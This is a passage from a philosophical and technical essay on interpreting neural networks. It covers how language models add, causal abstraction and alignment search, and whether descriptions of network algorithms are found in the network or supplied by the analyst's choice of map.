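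Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that beliefs are a better comparison than Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to the belief. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the tests that Millière wants but expect less tidy answers, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

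The reply deals with the objection about Life, since a simple pattern can describe a complicated system, but it doesn't settle where the pattern is, which matters for reduction. A preference for "are" over "is" is a pattern in outputs. A network that had memorised the right verb for every test sentence would show the same preference, so we can't infer much from the preference alone about how the network produces it. Millière is right that a claim about an algorithm needs evidence from inside the network.

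### How language models add

Addition is a hard case because researchers who examined the same models have described different mechanisms. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. On their account, specific neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and make the answers that fit it more likely.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent a number $a$ with a line and four circles:

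$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so this nine-number representation is called a generalised helix. The circle with period 10, for example, tracks a number's last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

To test the helix, they ran a model on a sum with a different first number, such as 20 + 5 instead of 30 + 5. They then replaced the activations for the first number with the helix's approximation of those for 30, and measured how much the logit for 35 rose. For comparison, they used the original activations for 30, and also an approximation of them from the nine directions in which the activations varied most. The best results at any layer of GPT-J were:

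| Task | Original activations | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Divide by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |

For addition, the helix keeps most of the effect of the original activations. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a scrambled order, it had no such effect, so the formula does not fit just anything. But the helix does worse than the nine main directions at division and multiplication, and the researchers accept that the models may use other structure for those tasks.

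Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock method. A few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. The evidence is strong for the helices but weaker for the clock. They rely mainly on the presence of a helix for $a+b$, which shows that the model has computed the sum, but not how it combined the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that small networks trained on modular addition that had been thought to use the clock method used a different one.

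By Dennett's standard, correct addition is a real pattern even in GPT-J's outputs. A table of its 10,000 answers takes 80,000 bits at 8 bits each. Listing the 1,950 exceptions to the addition rule takes about 43,000 bits if the wrong answers are also numbers below 256. But this doesn't help us decide whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm, since both accounts imply that it usually adds correctly.

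If GPT-J runs an addition algorithm, its wrong answers are noise, but if it uses heuristics, a wrong answer may be exactly what those heuristics should produce on that sum. Dennett describes two people who predict the same outputs from a machine but disagree about which outputs are errors, because they interpret it as running different programs. He holds that there may be no answer to which program it is really running. For GPT-J, researchers could check whether either account predicts particular wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only sums that the models got right, so they do not settle the question.

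The two accounts may also describe the same activations at different scales. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 3. If the neuron is active when the wave is above 0.5, it will respond to sums ending in 2, 3 or 4. Someone studying that neuron alone would call it a heuristic for the last digit, while someone studying many such neurons together might see a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark used helices to model the inputs to individual neurons, which fits this possibility but does not establish it.

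Later work has not settled on one account of how models do arithmetic. *All for One* (2025) reports that models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens, which agrees with part of the proposal for GPT-J. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the evidence for heuristics with studies that found separate pathways for different digits, and concludes that there is still no unified understanding. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same heuristic neurons work across symbols, text and code. If they don't, "this neuron recognises sums ending in 3" would need to specify whether the sum is in symbols, text or code.

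### Realism and instrumentalism

A realist about a description holds that its terms refer to things that exist, while an instrumentalist uses the description as a tool for prediction without making that claim. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a strong realist about beliefs. As Dennett presents this view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, with less noise, as structures in the brain.

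Dennett replies that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly process, and illustrates this with a second set of images. They began as blurred bands of dots. A program then repeatedly picked a small strip at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. The results look much like noisy bar codes, though they were not made by adding noise to perfect ones. Likewise, a model's correct sums could come from many rough heuristics, without any addition algorithm.

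Researchers can investigate this in a network, and the answer may differ between descriptions. The helix meets something like Fodor's standard for addition, because it matches the activations and can replace them while preserving much of their effect. "GPT-J can add" is a claim about behaviour and doesn't require a matching structure inside the model. Dennett declined to say whether the theory of real patterns was realist or instrumentalist. Both positions are compatible with the fact that the weights and input determine the output, and therefore how well each description fits.

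The choice between descriptions can still have serious consequences. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret Ella's beliefs and desires. Their interpretations are about equally reliable overall, but only Brown's predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his failure to predict it as noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is right. We can run a network to find out what it does on a particular input, but that doesn't settle which errors we can ignore in a short description. The errors can include the rare, dangerous cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott, even if the description easily counts as a real pattern.

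## Causal abstraction as a test of higher-level descriptions

Many algorithms can add numbers, so a model's correct sums don't show which one it uses. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by checking whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to explain what it takes for any system, whether a network or a brain, to carry out a computation.

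### Causal models and exact transformations

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each mechanism is a rule that sets the value of one variable based on the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and output, and whose weights determine the mechanisms.

An algorithm can be a causal model too. In a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists use to study abstract reasoning, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The obvious algorithm takes four inputs $A_1,\dots,A_4$ and computes

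$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

An intervention fixes a variable at some value, overriding the mechanism that usually sets it. For example, fixing $B_2$ at 1 makes the algorithm treat the second pair as a match whatever $A_3$ and $A_4$ are, so the answer depends only on the first pair.

To compare a low-level model $L$ with a high-level model $H$, a researcher supplies two maps. The map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if

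$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\text{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the change and runs the algorithm. Both routes must give the same values for all the algorithm's variables.

### A network that compares two pairs

In a constructive abstraction, the researcher assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and gives a rule for translating the group's values into a value of that high-level variable. Any low-level variables left over have no high-level counterpart.

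Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a handmade network that has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. It has three weight matrices, one for each layer and one for the output. Written out neuron by neuron, the first matrix gives the first layer's activations:

$$u_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad u_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad u_3=\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad u_4=\text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

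The second matrix combines these into the second layer's activations:

$$v_1=\text{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-u_3-u_4),\quad v_2=\text{ReLU}(u_3+u_4-u_1-u_2),\quad v_3=u_1+u_2,\quad v_4=u_3+u_4$$

The third matrix has the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which multiply $v_1$ to $v_4$ to give the output.

Write $a=|x_1-x_2|$ and $b=|x_3-x_4|$ for the gaps within the pairs. The first two neurons in the first layer work like the XOR network, so their sum is $a$, and the other two sum to $b$. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output is therefore

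$$y=\text{ReLU}\bigl(|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\bigr)$$

The paper's text gives the last two output weights as +0.99, but the network works only if they are negative. With +0.99, two pairs that both fail to match would give an output of 1.98 instead of 0, and the network would wrongly answer that their relations differ. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for a larger version of the network, with minus signs in both places.

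Each input $x_i$ corresponds to $A_i$. The first two neurons of the first layer correspond to $B_1$, which is 1 if their activations are equal, and the other two correspond to $B_2$ in the same way. The output corresponds to $C$, which is 1 if $y$ is zero. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input. The first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the answer should be "different". Take (0, 0, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches, as the source input. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but gives some activations the values they have on the source input. This is the patching described earlier, with a corresponding change to the algorithm. Here the third and fourth neurons of the first layer take their source values in the network, and $B_2$ takes its source value in the algorithm.

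| | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Second layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output $y$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | Different | Different | Same |
| Algorithm's $B_1$, $B_2$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | Different | Different | Same |

The network outputs "different" on both ordinary runs but "same" after the swap, as the algorithm predicts. Everything after the first layer depends on the first two neurons only through their sum, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The same holds for the second pair. The network and the algorithm must therefore agree for all 256 combinations of a base and a source, whether the researcher swaps $B_1$ or $B_2$.

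This network also meets Woodward's condition for leaving out detail. The first two neurons have activations (1, 0) on the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the pair (0, 1), but this difference doesn't affect the answer once we know that the pair doesn't match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every grouping of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here the researcher drops the second layer, merges the first two neurons into $B_1$, and merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "no match".

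### Values that no input produces

The rule for $B_1$ counts the first pair as a match whenever the first two neurons have equal activations. Suppose we set both activations to 1 while the second pair matches. The rule then gives $B_1=1$, so the algorithm's answer is "same". But $a$ is now 2, so the network's output is $2-1.98=0.02$ and its answer is "different".

The translation is undefined for the activations (1, 1), and the algorithm yields no prediction for them. This does not count against the abstraction, because no input can make both neurons positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to activations that inputs can produce, including mixtures from earlier interchange interventions.

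Many interpretability experiments go beyond this limit. For example, researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had observed. An input-restricted abstraction could be perfect and still not predict what a model does under such strong steering. The restriction also depends on which inputs are allowed. The handmade network gives wrong answers on some inputs other than 0 and 1.

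### Rotating the activations first

Training rarely produces neurons that fall into such neat groups. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden activations:

$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

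The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

Suppose a researcher proposes that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the proposal is right, replacing the base value of $h_1$ with its source value should have the same effect as changing the input to (1, 1), which gives the answer "true". The network's activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing only $h_1$ gives (0.60, 0.94), for a total of −0.26 and the answer "false". The proposal therefore fails, even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly.

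If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20°, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating the result forward by 20° gives (0.60, 1.28), for a total of 0.08 and the answer "true". The network did store the two inputs separately, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

For a rotation $R$, the general formula for such a swap is

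$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\bigl(P_0\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+P_1\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr)$$

where $P_1$ keeps only the coordinates that the researcher wants to replace and $P_0$ keeps the rest.

A rotation is a translation, meaning a reversible function that re-describes a model's state in new variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls a learned translation an alignment map. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system.

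Their definition allows translations much stranger than rotations. They describe a circuit that computes $D_1=[A_1=A_2]$ but computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four inputs, so changing $D_1$ never changes the answer. Comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$ still shows whether the two inputs in the second pair match, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. To fix $B_1$ at 1, the researcher has to fix $D_1$ at 1 and replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on translations, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so a claim of abstraction means little unless the researcher specifies which translations are allowed.

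Most work on language models searches for causal variables using only linear transformations of the activations, such as rotations. That choice has some support, since Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. A search limited to rotations could miss a variable stored this way.

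### Searching for an alignment

Exact agreement is rare in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. They run many interchange interventions on the network and the matching ones on the algorithm, and count how often the final answers agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{interventions after which the answers agree}}{\text{interventions tested}}$$

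If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same ordinary answers. A score of 1 on varied sources is much stronger evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all the algorithm's variables means that all the interventions in question have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

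Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find good rotations automatically. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each combination of base and source inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the network give those answers after a swap, while the network's weights stay frozen.

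They tested DAS on small networks that they had trained to do hierarchical equality perfectly, representing each object as a vector of random numbers. The scores below cover layers of different widths and several choices for the number of coordinates. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Proposed variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, best groups of neurons from a search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
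| Both relations, neuron groups closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both relations, after rotation | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| First pair's relation only, after rotation | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, after rotation | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

No grouping of neurons fits the algorithm well, but a rotation of the first layer fits it almost perfectly. The low scores for the first object's identity make this result more informative, because they show the search can't make every proposal succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried to split the part of the layer that stores the first pair's relation into parts that store the objects themselves. This scored about 0.50, so that part of the layer appears to store whether the objects match but not which objects they are.

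These scores may be somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same interventions used to fit the rotation. The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It did no better than chance on small networks, but its scores rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

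A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead. BERT, an older language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But the coordinates for the relation between the words could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. BERT was storing the two words there and had not yet worked out the relation between them. The swap still had the predicted effect because swapping both words also swaps their relation.

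Later work has made the search more practical for large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model, using a version that learns how many coordinates a variable needs. Researchers may also have to repeat the search at many places in a network. *PLOT* (2026) addressed this by matching the effects of all the algorithm's variables to candidate places jointly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal abstraction to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

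### When an abstraction holds only partly

A graded score depends on choices that the network doesn't determine. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list three: how to measure the difference between two results, how often each intervention comes up, and whether to report the average or another statistic, such as the worst case.

One example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 7 + 5, the last digit of the sum is 2, but the sum of the last digits is 12, an error of 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 involve a carry and give an error of 10, and the rest give none, so the average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. If the inputs are limited to digits too small to carry, both are zero. Geiger and colleagues suggest that, for safety reasons, people may need a description to be perfectly faithful on some inputs but not on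 others. They could not tell from an average over all inputs whether they have such a description.

Researchers can also claim that an algorithm describes the network on only some inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigns different algorithms to different sets of inputs, and measures the strength of the combined description by the share of inputs that get a non-trivial algorithm. Researchers can often make a description more accurate by claiming less, so its accuracy means little unless its strength is also known.

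To do this well, researchers need to know where a description works. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a logic task whose answer is

$$o_5=(o_1\text{ and }o_2)\text{ or }o_3$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are comparisons between items in the prompt, each true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test cases. The researchers began with a deliberately crude description that contained only the final answer $o_5$. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to store it, with an accuracy of about 0.78.

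That score could mean that the description is slightly wrong on every input, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each point is an input the model answers correctly. They connect two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the answer the description predicts in both directions. They look for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it.

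In the logic task, the set consisted mostly of inputs on which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false. On those inputs $o_5$ always equals $o_3$, so a place that stores only $o_3$ looks as if it stores the whole answer. A quick calculation supports this reading. If the three comparisons are independent and the place stores only $o_3$, the predicted answer should be right whenever the source's $o_3$ is true, which is half the time. When it is false, the prediction is right only if "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected accuracy is

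$$0.5+0.5\times0.625\approx0.81$$

which is close to the 0.78 that they measured. The imperfect score therefore came mainly from a missing variable rather than from noise. Li and colleagues added that variable, "$o_1$ and $o_2$", to the description and repeated the procedure. It led them to $o_1$ and eventually to the full hierarchy of steps. They also applied the method to factual recall and to how models keep track of which items belong together.

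This method replaces "this description is 78% accurate" with a more useful claim about which inputs the description covers. But it excludes every input that the model gets wrong, so it cannot explain the model's mistakes, such as GPT-J's wrong sums.

### What a successful abstraction shows

In the handmade network, anyone can derive the algorithm from the weights, given the translation and the set of allowed inputs. The short argument about $a$ and $b$ is a complete proof. The description is therefore reducible in the sense of derivability, and neither $B_1$ nor $B_2$ requires any causal power beyond that of the neurons.

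The algorithm nevertheless has causal implications of its own. On the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), it implies that the answer would have been "same" if the second pair had not matched. Someone can work this out without knowing any of the weights, and it is true of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard follow Woodward and others in holding that to explain something is to answer such what-if questions and identify what one could change to get a different result. By that standard, the algorithm explains the network's answers rather than just labeling them. It also applies to the trained networks, whose weights are different and whose neurons don't fall into the same groups.

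This weakens the case that high-level descriptions must be either irreducible or dispensable. Reductionists are right that the neurons and weights determine whether each what-if claim is true, but defenders of high-level explanation are also right that the claims don't mention neurons and remain true when many details of the neurons change.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that looking at a trained network's weights gives no insight into whether it implements the proposed algorithm. This is true for a person reading the numbers, but DAS can test the claim using only the network, some inputs and the algorithm. Getting the algorithm itself from the weights is harder, because DAS can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of. The repeated splitting by Li and colleagues is a step towards finding new ones.

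Standard tests also don't show how closely the algorithm's steps match the network's. They compare the results of interventions, so the strange circuit in which $D_1$ does nothing can pass. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must correspond to particular components of the low-level model. The handmade network nearly meets this condition. Its first two neurons compare the first pair, the next two compare the second, and the remaining neurons compare the results. Lorenz and Tull don't yet know how often typical abstractions meet the stronger condition.

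Causal abstraction also partly explains how an activation can mean something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. The neurons for $B_2$ meet all three. They indicate whether the second pair matches, they affect the answer, and swapping in values from a non-matching pair when the real pair matches makes the network answer incorrectly. We can therefore derive what these neurons represent from their causal role, but only if we already know what the inputs and output stand for. The same weights would work equally well for smiling and frowning faces or for arrows pointing up and down.

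The condition about being wrong brings back Dennett's problem of deciding which outputs are errors. If a network follows the algorithm but treats one pair of different objects as a match, it strictly implements a longer algorithm that includes this exception, and under that algorithm it has made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm and calling the exception an error, though neither follows from the longer algorithm's perfect score. The simpler algorithm may predict more in practice, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it.

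## Whether the network or the analyst supplies the description

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, an analyst needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If analysts can choose any map they like, the map may perform some of the computation that they then credit to the network. Philosophers raised this worry about physical systems in general long before anyone tested language models this way.

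### Coffee and traffic lights

In 1967, Hilary Putnam defended an early view that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this view makes the idea of carrying out a computation trivial, because almost any system would then carry out any computation.

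Suppose the lights at a pedestrian crossing show red, red, green and red over four seconds, because someone pressed the button. In the same four seconds, a cup of coffee cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77. If we label 78 degrees "green" and the other temperatures "red", the coffee goes through the same states as the lights.

Philosophers usually reply that the mapping must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. The coffee mapping fails this requirement because, without the button press, the lights would have stayed red, but the coffee would still have reached 78 degrees, which we labelled "green". David Chalmers also required that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation's state, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction includes both requirements because it compares an algorithm with a network under interventions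 on individual variables. It has been unclear whether these requirements are strict enough to single out one algorithm.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and running what remained as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

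A simpler network shows where so many labellings can come from:

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

| Input | (0, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron $h_1$ has three possible values, but a logic gate's output has only two. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", $h_1$ is an "or" gate, and if we count only 2, it is an "and" gate. In this network, only the "or" label works, because two "and" gates would not determine the output. But in one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, the same neuron could be either a "not both" gate or a "neither" gate.

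The output neuron is ambiguous as well. We can label it "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$". These labels differ only when $h_2$ is on and $h_1$ is off, which never happens on an ordinary run. We can use an intervention to decide between them. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give $h_2$ its value from (1, 1), the output is −2. If we count anything below 0.5 as off, this result fits "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" but not the other label.

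Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where interchange interventions always had the predicted effect. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, after discarding any that were contained in a larger one. In another network of the same size, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four had perfect mappings. Interventions therefore ruled out most of the candidates but left more than one.

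As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, after which the number did not change significantly. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

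These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may run that algorithm in both places. Many labellings may also differ only on combinations of values that never occur, as in the example above. The four formulas with perfect mappings are harder to dismiss, because they describe different steps and passed the same intervention tests.

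### Any algorithm in almost any network

Analysts have far more freedom if the map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some reversible map makes them agree under every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
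- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations at that layer would lead to that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost always meet the second. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to meet it in practice.

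XOR is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the algorithm copies $x_1$ into a variable $V$ before comparing $V$ with $x_2$. The map gives each input a code number and writes it in both coordinates:

| Input | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
| $V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first coordinate stands for $V$, and the second is spare. If (0, 0) is the base and (1, 0) is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 1), which no input produces. The 3 means that $V$ is now 1, and the 1 means that the base input has $x_2=0$, so the algorithm's answer is 1. We can choose which activations (3, 1) translates back into, so we pick some that make the network output 1. If we do the same for the other eleven mixed codes, the algorithm passes every test.

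We worked out those twelve answers ourselves, using the algorithm, and built them into the map. The network only had to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce both outputs. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough codes and activations, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Requiring the mapping to hold under interventions was supposed to exclude cases like the coffee, but here the mapping holds under every intervention the test allows.

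### Perfect scores with random weights

Because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They tested them on indirect-object identification, the task of completing "Tom threw the ball to" with the other person's name. Their algorithm for the task has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced.

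The experiments used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models of every size when their weights were random, and it fell after training in the smallest models. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

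A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for choosing names, so the map must have supplied it. The experiment also goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Other results show that the general construction is hard to carry out. Accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that were not in the map's training data. In small networks that judge whether two pairs show the same relation, non-linear maps found both relations in every layer, whereas rotations had found them mainly in the first. But the non-linear maps scored only about 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. They could fit 1,000 training examples of that algorithm but not 1.28 million, so they probably lacked the capacity to store such a complicated translation.

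Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, but allowing any reversible map may turn up algorithms that the network doesn't use. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. They never agreed on how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

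The complexity of the map seems to carry useful information. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, until even those with one or two layers reached perfect scores. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Dennett's test weighs a description's length against its errors, and it seems fair to count the map as part of the description. A map that contains a table of answers then saves no length, but this doesn't settle how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

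These results also limit what we learn by deriving a description from the weights. The weights determine whether an algorithm passes for a given map and set of inputs. But if it would pass equally well with random weights, we learn almost nothing about what training put in the trained weights. An analyst can check this by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network.

### The dispute over subspace illusions

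Even rotations can produce misleading results. Makelov and colleagues described one way, which they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is −1 or 1, depending on some feature of the input, but it doesn't affect later layers. The second is 0 on every input, but the output would change if it rose to 1. Training can leave dormant directions like this in place because they don't affect the loss.

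Suppose the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), and their values are swapped along the diagonal direction halfway between the two activation axes. The difference between the inputs, (2, 0), has a component of (1, 1) along the diagonal, so the swap turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The feature has no effect on the output in ordinary runs, but the swap changes the output, which makes it look as if the network stores and uses the feature along the diagonal.

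As *Parasite Features* recounts the dispute, Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on a direction that later layers don't use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie partly along such a direction. For example, a network might store a feature as (−1, −1) or (1, 1) while its later layers use only the first number. Swapping along the diagonal then changes the unused second number as well, but the diagonal is the direction along which the network stores the feature.

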